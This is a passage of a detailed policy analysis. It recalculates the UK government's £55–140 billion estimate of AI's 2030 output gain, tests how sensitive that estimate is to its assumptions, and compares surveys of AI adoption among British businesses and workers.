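3. The OECD's extra annual growth, g, compounds over ten years into a total productivity gain: G = (1 + g)^10 − 1. With g at 0.97%, the total is 10.1%.
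4. Multiplying the total gain by the adjustment gives the gain by year x: Pₓ = G × Sₓ. For 2030 it is 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%.
5. Multiplying that percentage by baseline output, Yₓ, gives the gain in pounds: Pₓ × Yₓ. For 2030 it is 4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion.

Recalculating the last line from the percentages shown gives £116 billion, because DSIT rounded them for display but not in its calculation.

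The first equation affects the timing most. In the medium scenario, adoption grows by about 25% a year from a low base, so the share of firms using AI rises by just over one percentage point in the first year and by more than nine in the last. Most of the productivity gain therefore comes after 2030.

Compounding, by contrast, matters little. Ten years at 0.97% would add up to 9.7% without it, against 10.1% with it.

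For the baseline in the fifth equation, DSIT increased 2024 GVA by about 10.6%, the six-year GDP growth it took from the OBR's March 2025 forecasts. Applying GDP growth to GVA should introduce little error, since the two move closely together.

### The three scenarios for 2030

DSIT gave a range of £55 billion to £140 billion without saying which scenario produced which end, but it published the inputs needed to calculate all three. The 2030 results for the slow and rapid scenarios in the table are independent calculations from those inputs, not figures that DSIT published.

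| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in 2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Adoption in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra productivity growth a year | 0.39 points | 0.97 points | 1.27 points |
| Adoption in 2030 (equation 1) | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of the ten-year gain reached by 2030 (equation 2) | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Productivity gain by 2034 (equation 3) | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
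| Productivity gain by 2030 (equation 4) | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra output in 2030 (equation 5) | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

The results for the slow and rapid scenarios match the two ends of DSIT's range, which confirms that the £140 billion figure comes from the rapid scenario. That figure depends on about 22% of firms using AI intensively by 2030.

The medium result is much closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, partly because only the slow scenario leaves out the extra software built around AI models. Timing also narrows the range in 2030, because when adoption has further to rise, a larger part of the rise comes late. By 2030 the rapid scenario has reached only 37% of its ten-year gain, against 49% for the slow one. The rapid gain is therefore 2.6 times the slow gain in 2030, compared with 3.4 times by 2034.

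In the rapid scenario, output would grow by about 16% between 2024 and 2030, instead of the 10.6% that DSIT had assumed. AI would therefore increase growth over those six years by about half.

### What the range covers

DSIT's three results range from £55 billion to £140 billion. Each shows what the gain would be if adoption and software followed a particular path and everything else in the model were right. DSIT did not say how likely any scenario was, so the range does not imply, for example, a 90% chance that the gain will fall within it. DSIT acknowledged the uncertainty and said it would update the analysis as new evidence emerged.

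£140 billion is the highest of three results, not the upper limit that "up to" suggests. The gain would be larger if firms adopted AI faster than people took up mobile phones, or if AI sped up work by more than the OECD assumed.

DSIT published an amount for 2030 only, but its equations work for any year between 2024 and 2034. The next table is again independent arithmetic. It assumes that the baseline grows by about 1.7% a year, the average rate implied by DSIT's figures. The actual forecasts vary a little from year to year, so the amounts for years other than 2030 are approximate.

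| Year | Slow (£ billion) | Medium (£ billion) | Rapid (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | 45 | 49 |
| 2028 | 37 | 73 | 83 |
| 2030 | 55 | 117 | 141 |
| 2032 | 81 | 190 | 240 |
| 2034 | 121 | 308 | 409 |

Each amount is for one year only, which ministers have not always made clear. The UK government's *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal*, a press release of 23 October 2025, said AI could add "as much as £140 billion to UK output each year by 2030". Readers could easily take this to mean £140 billion in every year from 2025 to 2030, or £840 billion in total. Even in the rapid scenario, the gains over those six years add up to about £480 billion.

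### 2030 or 2035?

On 8 June 2026, the UK government gave two different dates for reaching the £140 billion. In its interim response to the AI Champions, it said that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion "by 2030". At the AI Adoption Summit, Reeves cited the same OECD growth rates but said they could mean up to £140 billion of additional output "by 2035", according to *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package* (2026) by the trade body techUK.

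DSIT's model runs only to 2034, but that is close enough to test the later date. In the rapid scenario, productivity is 13.5% higher by then and the baseline is about £3 trillion, so the gain is roughly £400 billion. The gain is rising steeply at that point, and another year would make it larger still. If £140 billion is the most that AI could add in 2030, it cannot also be the most that AI could add in 2035. (The £400 billion here has nothing to do with the £400 billion that Google and others have cited for 2030. The two amounts match by coincidence.)

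Taken literally, Reeves's version is far more pessimistic than DSIT's. Her maximum for 2035 is less than half the medium scenario's figure for 2034 and only slightly above the slow scenario's. She is unlikely to have meant that, since she was a chancellor promoting AI to business leaders.

The most likely explanation is a drafting error. The OECD's growth rates apply to a decade, and Reeves introduced them as estimates for "the next decade". Whoever wrote the next sentence may have assumed that the amount in pounds also applied to the end of that decade. The Treasury could instead have made a more cautious calculation of its own, but it does not appear to have published one, and a separate method would be unlikely to produce exactly the same £140 billion.

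DSIT published only the 2030 result, but it seems to have had the baseline it needed to give Reeves a figure for a later year too. In a footnote to the explainer, it cited OBR growth forecasts for a second period, printed as "2030-2025" but presumably meant to be 2030 to 2035.

### After the change of prime minister

The figure outlasted the government that introduced it, though ministers did not always use it. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records evidence that three ministers gave to MPs on 8 July 2026, shortly before Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. John Cooper, a Conservative member, asked them about the "overall prize" of driving AI across industry and business. Blair McDougall, whose brief covered small firms and industrial strategy, replied that AI was one of the answers to Britain's productivity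 problem, but gave no figure.

McDougall later told the committee that adoption was "often quite widespread but quite shallow". Firms that are only trying out chatbots do not count as adopters in the OECD's model, so shallow use would not put the country on the rapid path.

Burnham's chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In it, he said that every firm, hospital and school could benefit from AI, but he gave no estimate of the economic gain.

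The new government repeated the range two days later, in answer to a question from Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP. Spencer had asked what evidence supported an older claim in the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister in the renamed business department, answered that the claim came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Narayan wrote that the government had since made "a more recent assessment", equivalent to £55 billion to £140 billion of GVA in 2030.

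Narayan's answer is clearer than most earlier statements. He gave the whole range, tied it to a single year and called the estimates "hugely uncertain". He also presented the assessment as the government's own, whereas ministers had usually credited the OECD. That is fairer to the OECD, although he used its growth rates without mentioning it.

Narayan also gave a "central adoption estimate" of £120 billion, which appears to be the £117 billion from DSIT's medium scenario, rounded up. It is central only because it uses the middle of three adoption paths, and DSIT never said that path was the most likely. Still, £120 billion is a better single number to quote than £140 billion, because it does not depend on the fastest path.

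Narayan's answer attributed the gain to "AI adoption and data investment", but none of DSIT's five equations includes investment in data. He may have meant that firms need good data before they can use AI well. If the government has added a separate gain from data to its model, the total has not changed.

On 6 November, Stan (2026) covered the exchange for the news site The Next Web in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*. Stan correctly traced the range to the explainer and noted that Narayan had not withdrawn the £400 billion, but wrote that the government "now expects" AI to add £55 billion to £140 billion. That wording is firmer than Narayan's "could" and suggests a new forecast, although the range was a year old by then and only the central estimate was new to the public debate.

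The government does not appear to have published the update that DSIT promised in January. The AI Economics Institute, which Reeves announced at the June summit, could produce one. The Treasury and DSIT run it jointly, and the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson chairs it. Its role is to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth. Large British employers promised to share data with it, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share information on how people and firms in the UK use AI. Such data could help replace the estimated 5% starting rate of adoption with a measured one.

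## How much does the result depend on DSIT's assumptions?

The result depends heavily on when the gain arrives and on whether people who lose their jobs to AI find other work, but very little on DSIT's output forecast. Changing one assumption at a time moves the top of the range from £141 billion to anywhere between £86 billion and £223 billion.

The £117 billion in the table is DSIT's own figure. The other amounts are independent calculations using DSIT's equations and inputs. The changes can't be added together because some overlap.

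| Extra output in 2030 (£ billion) | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | 55 | 117 | 141 |
| Count only adoption added since 2024 | 44 | 97 | 120 |
| The same, with S-shaped adoption | 48 | 118 | 161 |
| Same growth every year | 67 | 169 | 223 |
| Adoption of 3% in 2024, not 5% | 45 | 96 | 115 |
| Adoption of 8% in 2024, not 5% | 66 | 142 | 171 |
| OBR growth forecasts of November 2025 | 54 | 116 | 140 |
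| Count only output beyond the OBR's forecast | 38 | 100 | 124 |
| Unemployment of 5.5%, not 4.1% | 13 | 74 | 98 |
| Gains arrive two years after adoption | 38 | 75 | 86 |
| AI speeds up tasks by 40%, not 30% | 73 | 157 | 189 |

### The starting point

DSIT's method has a flaw that inflates the early years. It calculates each year's gain by multiplying the ten-year gain by that year's adoption as a share of adoption in 2034. But 5% of firms were already using AI in 2024, which is a twelfth of the 60% assumed for 2034 in the rapid scenario. The formula therefore gives a twelfth of the ten-year gain in 2024, before any more firms have adopted AI. That is about 1.1% of output, or £29 billion. The medium scenario gives almost the same amount, and the slow one about £17 billion.

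Those firms may well have become more productive, but the official figure for 2024 output already includes any gains they made. DSIT built its baseline on that figure, so it counted those gains twice.

Counting only the adoption added since 2024 would correct this error. In the rapid scenario, adoption rises by 17 percentage points by 2030, out of a total rise of 55 points by 2034. On that basis, the country would have 31% of its ten-year gain by 2030, rather than DSIT's 37%, and the range for 2030 would fall to about £44 billion to £120 billion. The error shrinks over time and disappears in 2034, when both methods give the full gain.

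The 5% adoption rate for 2024 is only an estimate. If the true rate was 3%, DSIT's equations would give £115 billion for the rapid scenario, and if it was 8%, they would give £171 billion. A higher starting rate gives a larger figure, even though it leaves less adoption to do, because both tests keep the 2034 adoption rate and the ten-year gain fixed. Starting higher therefore only brings more of that gain forward.

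### Timing

The simplest way to spread the gain over time would be to apply the OECD's average growth rate every year. An extra 1.27% of growth a year for six years would raise output by 7.9%, or £223 billion. The slow scenario would raise it by £67 billion.

DSIT's compounding adoption curve was a much more cautious choice. On the S-shaped paths that Filippucci, Gal and colleagues used, adoption speeds up sooner.

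If adoption followed a standard S-curve that started at 5% in 2024, passed through each scenario's 2034 rate and eventually levelled off at 100%, the rapid scenario would have 28% of firms using AI intensively by 2030, compared with 22% in DSIT's version. The gain from adoption added since 2024 would be £161 billion in the rapid scenario and £118 billion in the medium one. The medium figure is almost exactly the same as DSIT's own. DSIT's two simplifications therefore roughly cancel out in the medium scenario and make the result a little too low in the rapid one.

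The result also depends on the assumed limit on adoption. If only 70% of firms ever adopted AI, but 60% had still done so by 2034, the adoption curve would have to rise earlier, and the rapid result for 2030 would be about £214 billion.

DSIT's caution about 2030 makes its model less believable for later years, because the postponed gain has to arrive by 2034. In the rapid scenario, AI would add about 2.7 percentage points to growth in 2034 alone, more than twice the OECD's average. This is a good reason not to use the equations to forecast the mid-2030s, even though their result for 2030 is reasonable.

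### The baseline forecast

On 26 November 2025, two months before DSIT published the explainer, the OBR lowered its forecast for growth in every year from 2026. DSIT kept the baseline it had built on the March forecast.

The table shows both forecasts of GDP growth after inflation. The BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* gives the March rates for 2026 onwards, and Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives the November rates for the same years. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) gives the rates for 2025.

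| Year | March 2025 forecast | November 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 2027 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2028 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| 2029 | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The OBR lowered these forecasts because it now expected productivity, measured as output per hour, to grow by 1.0% a year in the medium term, down from 1.3%. It had expected a rebound after the pandemic and the energy crisis, as had happened after earlier shocks, but by late 2025 there was little sign of one. It also expected weaker trade to hold productivity back, as would the growth of health and social care, where output per worker is relatively low.

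The downgrade alone took 1.3 percentage points off the OBR's forecast for total growth over the forecast period, or roughly £36 billion of output in 2029. But statisticians had also revised up their estimate of output in 2024, and 2025 had begun well, so the new forecast started from a higher level. Its figure for output in 2029 was only 0.1% lower than in the March forecast.

Even without that luck, the AI figure would barely have changed. If DSIT had kept its 2024 figure and used the November growth rates, with 1.5% growth again in 2030, its baseline would have been about £2,806 billion instead of £2,840 billion. The rapid result would have fallen by less than £2 billion. DSIT calculated the gain as a percentage of the baseline, so a 1% smaller economy reduces the gain by 1%, or £1.4 billion.

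The OBR's later forecasts do not change this. In its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR expects higher energy prices and interest rates to reduce growth in 2027 to about 1%, but it expects output to return by 2030 to roughly the level it forecast in the spring.

DSIT's baseline assumes growth of 10.6% over six years, which matches the forecast for growth after inflation, so the £140 billion is in 2024 prices. With the price rises that the OBR forecast in March 2026, the same gain would be about £160 billion in 2030 prices.

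### Does the OBR's forecast already include AI?

The OBR does include a gain from AI, but a much smaller one than DSIT's. It analysed AI's effect on productivity in an annex to *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper it published with its November forecast. In its central forecast, AI's contribution to annual productivity growth rises as adoption spreads, reaching 0.2 percentage points by 2030. The OBR kept that figure in October 2026, while calling the scale and timing of any effect "highly uncertain".

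If the contribution builds up evenly from zero in 2025, AI will have raised output by a total of about 0.6%, or £17 billion, by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, adoption added since 2024 contributes £44 billion, well over twice as much.

The OBR is less pessimistic about the following years. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reports that the OBR estimated AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of the decade. Much of its disagreement with DSIT about 2030 is therefore about when the gain will come.

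The rapid scenario also looks high beside the OBR's expectations for the whole economy. In that scenario, AI adds just over one percentage point to growth in 2030. Added to the 1.3% productivity growth the OBR had expected in March 2025, that makes about 2.4%, faster than the average of 2.1% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis. The OBR expects AI to help less over the next five years than computers and communications technology did in that decade. Even its optimistic scenario, which combines a bigger gain from AI with a stronger recovery from past shocks, has productivity growing by 1.5% a year.

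Whether DSIT counted AI twice depends on what the £140 billion is supposed to measure. If DSIT's baseline already contains £17 billion from AI, a baseline without AI would be about £2,823 billion, and 5.0% of that is still roughly £141 billion. DSIT's figure would therefore still be a reasonable estimate of AI's total contribution under its other assumptions. But the whole amount shouldn't be added to the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast, because £17 billion of it would already be there. The extra output beyond the forecast would be about £124 billion in the rapid scenario and £38 billion in the slow one. This extra output is what matters to a chancellor, whose tax and spending plans already rely on the OBR's forecast.

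However, the £17 billion comes from the November forecast, and DSIT used the one from March. The OBR does not appear to have published a separate figure for AI in March, when it assumed that TFP growth would return to halfway between its averages before and after the financial crisis. Those averages include the benefits of earlier technologies, such as the internet and smartphones. If AI is the next in that series, a forecast based on past averages already includes part of its effect. DSIT's method adds the effect of AI to normal progress, but nobody can tell in advance how much of that progress would have happened without AI.

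### What happens to the workers

DSIT's last equation applies a productivity gain directly to national output, which works only if people keep doing the same total amount of work. An insurer with 21 claims handlers who each become 5% more productive could settle 5% more claims with the same staff, or the same number of claims with 20. In the second case, the firm's productivity rises but its output doesn't, and national output rises only when the person who left starts producing something else.

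The OBR's March 2026 *Economic and fiscal outlook* includes a scenario of this kind, called "technological displacement". Unemployment settles at 5.5%, instead of falling to 4.1% by 2030 as in the central forecast. People still in work become productive enough to keep GDP the same as in that forecast. The OBR assumed this exact balance to explore the consequences, and did not estimate it or say how likely it was.

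The £140 billion is sensitive to job losses. The same rise in unemployment would mean about half a million fewer people in work. If those people would have been as productive as the average worker, DSIT's model would give a gain of £98 billion instead of £141 billion in the rapid scenario, and £13 billion instead of £55 billion in the slow one. The gain would disappear if employment fell by about 1.7 million in the rapid scenario, or by about 670,000 in the slow one.

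These calculations probably exaggerate the loss from any given number of redundancies, because some people who lose their jobs to AI would have earned less than average and so would probably have produced less. But counting only the unemployed leaves out people who stop looking for work, and the OBR notes that their number may also grow if long-term unemployment rises.

The result also depends on how quickly people who lose their jobs find new ones. If most do so within a year, a steady flow of redundancies would reduce output only slightly. A training programme such as AI Skills Boost could help if it reaches people who need to change occupation. In its central forecast, the OBR expects unemployment to fall back even as AI raises productivity. But in March 2026 it said that some of the recent rise in unemployment might last, and that AI's effect on the labour market was not yet clear.

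In the displacement scenario, real earnings also do not rise with productivity, so companies keep a larger share of national income as profit. The OBR put the effective tax rate at around 40% on income from work and 17% on company profits. The Treasury would therefore collect less tax from an economy of the same size, while more people were out of work.

### Better AI than the model assumes

DSIT's estimate uses task ratings that assume the capabilities of 2023 language models, and it does not account for progress since then. The models of 2026 are far more capable and can carry out long pieces of work, such as writing and testing a computer program, with little supervision.

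Better AI could raise the estimate by speeding up more tasks or by saving more time on each one. In finance and the other most exposed services, the OECD economists already count up to 80% of tasks as exposed, and going from 80% to 100% would increase the gain there by only a quarter. Construction and farming have more tasks left to add, but much of that work is physical, and a better language model cannot do it.

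The time saved on each task could increase much more. Suppose a complicated insurance claim takes five hours, and AI can help with the three spent reading documents and writing. Cutting those three hours by 30% saves 54 minutes. An AI system that did nearly all of the reading and writing, leaving the handler only to check it, might cut them by 90%, saving two hours and 42 minutes.

If the gain on each task were 40% instead of the OECD's 30%, the rapid result would be about £189 billion. That increase is modest compared with the difference between a 2023 chatbot and a system that can finish a task alone, so changing the assumption about AI's capabilities could probably raise the estimate the most. BCG, which also counted only what AI can do now, describes its own estimates as conservative.

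The work people still have to do limits how much output can rise, though, and this limit matters more as AI gets faster at the rest. In the insurance example, the handler still needs two hours to telephone the customer, inspect the damage and agree a settlement. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the firm could handle only two and a half times as many claims, and it would benefit only if it had that many to handle.

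### Slow change inside firms

DSIT did not allow for the time firms need to work out how to use a better model. Until a firm has changed who does what and decided which mistakes it can tolerate, it may gain little or even become less productive, as the American manufacturers in McElheran and colleagues' study did at first.

If the gain came two years after adoption, output in 2030 would reflect the 2028 adoption rate, and DSIT's range would fall to between £38 billion and £86 billion. The rapid scenario would lose the most because so much of its adoption comes just before 2030.

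More capable AI might shorten this delay by doing some of the work of writing and connecting software. It could also lengthen the delay if firms use it to run whole processes, because they would have to redesign those processes and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong, whereas giving staff a chatbot requires little reorganisation. The OECD's adoption paths don't show which effect would be larger, because they do not depend on how good AI becomes.

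For 2030, a two-year delay would more than offset a fairly large improvement in AI. Even if AI sped up each task by 40%, the rapid scenario with the delay would give about £115 billion, less than the £140 billion that DSIT announced.

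## What do the "one in five workers" and "one in six businesses" figures measure?

Both figures come from surveys that DSIT commissioned, and both were out of date when it announced the training. A survey in early 2024 found that 21% of workers felt confident using AI at work. Telephone interviews in spring 2025 found that one in six businesses used AI, and a repeat of that survey a year later found that 32% did. The business surveys count almost any use of AI, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 5% of firms that DSIT's model starts from.

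### One in five workers

The UK Government's press release attributed the 21% to "research published today". The report came out that day, but the polling company Ipsos had carried out the survey almost two years earlier, between 29 February and 7 March 2024. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes a random sample of 1,189 adults, of whom 591 were in work. Ipsos asked those 591 how confident they felt in their "ability to use Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools" at work.

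Among workers, 21% felt confident, 25% felt unconfident and 49% chose neither. Only a quarter said they lacked confidence, but a reader of the press release could easily assume that 79% did. Many of those who chose neither may have had no experience to judge by, since 40% of people in work had never used AI there. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way.

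Confidence also varied by skill. When Ipsos asked people about AI in daily life, 40% felt confident communicating with an AI system, but only 15% felt confident keeping their information safe while using one.

The survey gives little support to the idea that workers need confidence before they will use AI. Fenton and colleagues do not break down use by confidence, but they report that 36% of workers had used AI at work in the month before the survey. Even if every confident worker was among them, 15% of workers had used AI without feeling confident, which is about two in five users.

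Confident people may still use AI more often or for harder tasks, but using AI can also build confidence. AI specialists interviewed for a companion report, *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues, 2026), stressed learning by doing and wanted employers to encourage staff to use AI so that their confidence would grow. A single survey cannot show whether confidence or AI use comes first.

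The 21% figure is probably too low now, because far more people have tried AI tools. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in May and June 2026 that 55% of people in work used AI for their work or education.

### One in six businesses

The business figure comes from DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, for which interviewers telephoned 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees between 12 February and 2 May 2025. They asked the person in charge of technology about five kinds of AI, including text generation, image processing and machine learning. A business counted as a user if it was using or piloting at least one. The survey found that 16% were users, 5% planned to adopt AI, and 80% neither used it nor planned to.

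The 16% figure counts each firm once, whatever its size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees made up 91% of the sample after it was weighted to match the business population, so the figure mostly describes small firms. Among large businesses, those with 250 or more employees, the rate was 36%.

DSIT acknowledges that its survey misses "shadow" use, where staff use a chatbot without their managers knowing. Only 9% of the businesses that interviewers tried to reach completed the survey, and weighting by size and industry cannot correct for every difference between firms that answer and firms that don't. The researchers did remove one likely source of bias by rewriting the introduction to talk about advances in technology, after some firms without AI felt in early tests that a survey about AI was not relevant to them.

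Wickett-Whyte and colleagues report that 31% of UK employers were already using AI "in some form" in spring 2024, a year before DSIT's survey found 16%. Interviewers for both surveys telephoned businesses from the same commercial database. The earlier survey had only 801 respondents, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, and AI use surely did not halve in a year. The earlier survey's broader question probably explains much of the gap, along with differences in which firms took part. DSIT published the 31% figure on the same day as its press release, but used the lower figure in the release.

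### Why other surveys disagree

The figures in the press release are inconsistent. The UK Government's third source note gives an AI usage rate of 24.3% for micro businesses, those with fewer than ten employees, and 44.4% for large ones. If only one in six businesses used AI, the rate for micro businesses should be below 16%.

Those two percentages come from the ONS's Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary survey that runs every fortnight. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than Just Plug & Play*, show the rates for every size of firm in 2025:

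- **0–9 employees:** 24.3%
- **10–49 employees:** 27.2%
- **50–99 employees:** 35.6%
- **100–249 employees:** 38.2%
- **250 or more employees:** 44.4%

They seem to be from late December 2025, when the ONS put the rate at 25% for all businesses and 44% for large ones, according to Caithness Business' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026), a repost of part of the official bulletin. DSIT finished its interviews almost eight months earlier, so some of the difference is growth. The surveys also cover different firms, since DSIT left out businesses with fewer than five employees and the ONS leaves out finance.

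The IMF's figure is harder to explain. Bellon and colleagues put UK adoption at 34% in mid-2025, citing the ONS's June survey, but that was not the share of all UK businesses using AI. Six months later, the ONS rate was still only 27.2% for firms with 10 to 49 employees, and it exceeded 34% only among those with 50 or more. The IMF economists may have given larger firms more weight to match the European survey they compared Britain with.

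Surveys of senior executives produce the highest rates. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. The ONS gives the British figure from this research as 71%. An executive may count any use anywhere in the company, and a large company is more likely to have someone using AI. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

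All the surveys with a recent comparison show rapid growth. The government's second survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), included 3,503 interviews between 7 January and 21 April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reported in November that the survey found use had doubled in a year, from 16% ("one in six") to 32% (about one in three). The British Chambers of Commerce, a partner in AI Skills Boost, found a rise from 35% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, according to *Major jump in tech adoption* from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex.

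| Source | What counts as use | Businesses covered | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD estimate in DSIT's model | Regular use in core business functions | No survey | 2024 | 5% |
| Wickett-Whyte and colleagues | Use "in some form" | Employers outside the public sector | March–June 2024 | 31% |
| DSIT | Using or piloting at least one AI technology | 5 or more employees | February–May 2025 | 16% |
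| Bellon and colleagues, from ONS data | Any use | Size not stated | June 2025 | 34% |
| UK Government, from ONS data | At least one AI technology | 0–9 employees | Probably December 2025 | 24.3% |
| UK Government, from ONS data | At least one AI technology | 250 or more employees | Probably December 2025 | 44.4% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, UK figure from the ONS | At least one AI technology, according to executives | Size not stated | Published in early 2026 | 71% |
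| Government's second survey, from Ingham | Any use | UK businesses | January–April 2026 | 32% |
| British Chambers of Commerce, from ISER | "Actively using AI" | Size not stated | 2026 | 54% |
| ONS | At least one AI technology | 0–9 employees | June 2026 | 28% |
| ONS | At least one AI technology | 10 or more employees | June 2026 | 35% |
| ONS | At least one AI technology | 250 or more employees | June 2026 | 49% |

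The ONS figures are the best available for the share of firms that use AI at all. The ONS has asked businesses about AI since 2023, and in June 2026 it had answers from 38,637 of them, about 27% of those it approached. The government's second survey gives a similar result, although its first gave a much lower one.

### Are micro businesses "45% less likely" to use AI?

DSIT's calculation is correct, as the 20.1 percentage point difference between 44.4% and 24.3% is 45.3% of the large-firm rate. But DSIT took the overall rate from its own survey and the gap from the ONS. In DSIT's survey, 36% of large businesses and 14% of those with five to nine employees used AI, which would have made the smaller ones 61% less likely to use it. In the ONS figures for June 2026, the gap is 43%, so it has hardly changed since December.

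Counting firms also exaggerates the difference between small and large ones. A supermarket chain counts as a user if one department tries a chatbot, while a plumber with six staff has far fewer people who might try one. Small firms that do adopt AI tend to have a larger share of staff using it, with an average of 38% in the smallest adopters in DSIT's survey and 20% in the large ones. Multiplying these shares by the adoption rates suggests that AI was used by about 5% of all staff in the smallest firms and about 7% in large ones, which makes the smallest firms' share roughly a quarter lower.

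### Room for gains, or a sign of obstacles?

Low adoption could mean that most of the gain is still to come, if AI helps the firms that use it. But cheap chatbots had been available for more than two years by spring 2025, so firms that still didn't use them may have had a good reason. Their answers about what held them back offer some evidence of whether they did.

DSIT's interviewers asked non-users what was preventing them from adopting AI, and users what had prevented them in the past. Firms could name several barriers. The most common were having no identified use for AI (71%) and limited skills, expertise or knowledge (60%). Interviewers then asked how significant each barrier was. The last column below multiplies the first two to estimate the share of all firms that found each barrier significant.

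| Barrier | Firms naming it | Of those, share calling it significant | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identified use | 71% | 62% | 44% |
| Limited skills, expertise or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| No tools or platforms for developing AI | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Projects too complex | 29% | 70% | 20% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost too high | 23% | 76% | 17% |

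In its summary, DSIT calls ethical concerns the most significant barrier, but this is true only among the 22% of firms that named such concerns. Across all firms, the biggest barrier is having no use for AI, followed by a lack of skills.

The main barrier to adopting AI differs between firms that plan to adopt it and firms that don't. Among firms with no plans to adopt AI, 81% had not identified a use for it and 59% lacked skills. Among those planning to adopt it, limited skills were the most common barrier, at 68%. Firms that see no use for AI have little reason to train staff in it, so training is a more obvious remedy for those planning to adopt it, which made up only 5% of businesses.

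Some of those firms are probably right. In construction, 88% of firms neither used AI nor planned to, and the OECD's economists found relatively few tasks there that a language model could speed up. Adoption was much higher, at 43%, in information and communication, where they found many such tasks. Low average adoption therefore reduces economic output by less than it seems to, because many of the firms without AI have less to gain from it.

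But a business may also have "no identified use" for AI because nobody there has looked for one. One large retailer told DSIT's interviewers that it was not using AI tools because it did not know what was available. In the 2024 employer survey, only 34% said their senior leaders could identify new opportunities to use AI. Coyle and colleagues find that good management practices are more closely associated with adopting AI than with adopting other technologies, and that firms that are good at setting targets are more likely to use AI. The missing skill may often be a manager's ability to see where AI would help, which a short course in writing prompts might not teach.

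The growth since 2025 also suggests that many firms' objections to AI, such as having no identified use for it, were weak. Only 5% of businesses said in spring 2025 that they planned to adopt AI, but the share using it rose by 16 percentage points in the following year. If the two surveys are comparable, at least 11% of businesses went from having no plans to using AI within about a year.

Evidence on whether a lack of skills holds back AI adoption is mixed. Bellon and colleagues found that AI-relevant skills explained more of the variation in AI adoption between countries than infrastructure or openness to trade did. In DSIT's survey, 54% of firms already using AI said limited skills had held back wider use. But 71% of the AI users in the 2024 employer survey said a lack of staff with AI skills had not been a problem.

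The ONS figures for June 2026 are lower still. Only about 18% of businesses with 100 to 249 employees, where the problem was particularly evident, said a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed adoption. Among all firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barriers. The ONS asked only about the previous three months, while DSIT set no time limit, so DSIT's 60% and the ONS's 18% are not directly comparable. But they show that the reported size of the skills problem depends heavily on how the question is asked.

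### Is adoption ahead of DSIT's model?

AI adoption in Britain appears to be years ahead of even the rapid scenario behind the £140 billion. In DSIT's equations, between 7% and 8% of firms use AI in 2026, depending on the scenario, and the share does not reach 35% until about 2032 in the rapid scenario. In June 2026, the ONS found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees were using AI.

However, most surveys also count the occasional users that the OECD's definition leaves out, and stricter measures give much lower rates. In June 2026 the ONS asked for the first time how extensively firms use AI, and only 10% of AI-using firms with ten or more employees said they used it extensively. That is about 3.5% of all firms of that size, less than half of what the model assumes for 2026. The ONS also reports that at 15% of businesses, more than half of employees use AI in their daily work, but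 it does not make clear whether this means 15% of all businesses or only of those using AI. If it means only those using AI, the share of all firms is about 5%.

Earlier surveys vary in the same way. In DSIT's 2025 survey, about a fifth of businesses using AI said that more than half their staff used it, which is equivalent to just over 3% of all businesses. But 53% of users said their organisation used it "constantly", equivalent to about 8% of all businesses. The model assumes about 6% for that year. In the 2024 employer survey, 94% of users said they did not rely on AI, so less than 2% of all employers might have relied on it. None of these measures matches the OECD's definition, so they cannot show whether the 5% starting point was right. They do suggest that it was roughly the right size, and more likely too high than far too low.

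AI use has spread among firms without becoming much deeper so far. Between September 2023 and June 2026, the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI almost tripled, from about 12% to 35%, while the average number of AI technologies per firm using AI rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. The number of technologies is an imperfect measure of depth, because a firm can benefit a lot from a single tool. But if most new users keep using AI only lightly, the survey rate could pass the rapid scenario's 60% well before 2034 without the gain DSIT calculated.

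## How much of the £140 billion could the training deliver?

The training could probably deliver only a small part of the £140 billion. DSIT's estimate for the training is just over £7.5 billion a year, a little over 5% of that figure, and it depends on a 1% productivity gain that DSIT assumed rather than measured. Pilots run by Google suggest that a few hours of good teaching can get many more people using AI, but the evidence on how much more they produce comes from learners' own guesses.

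### DSIT's estimate for the training

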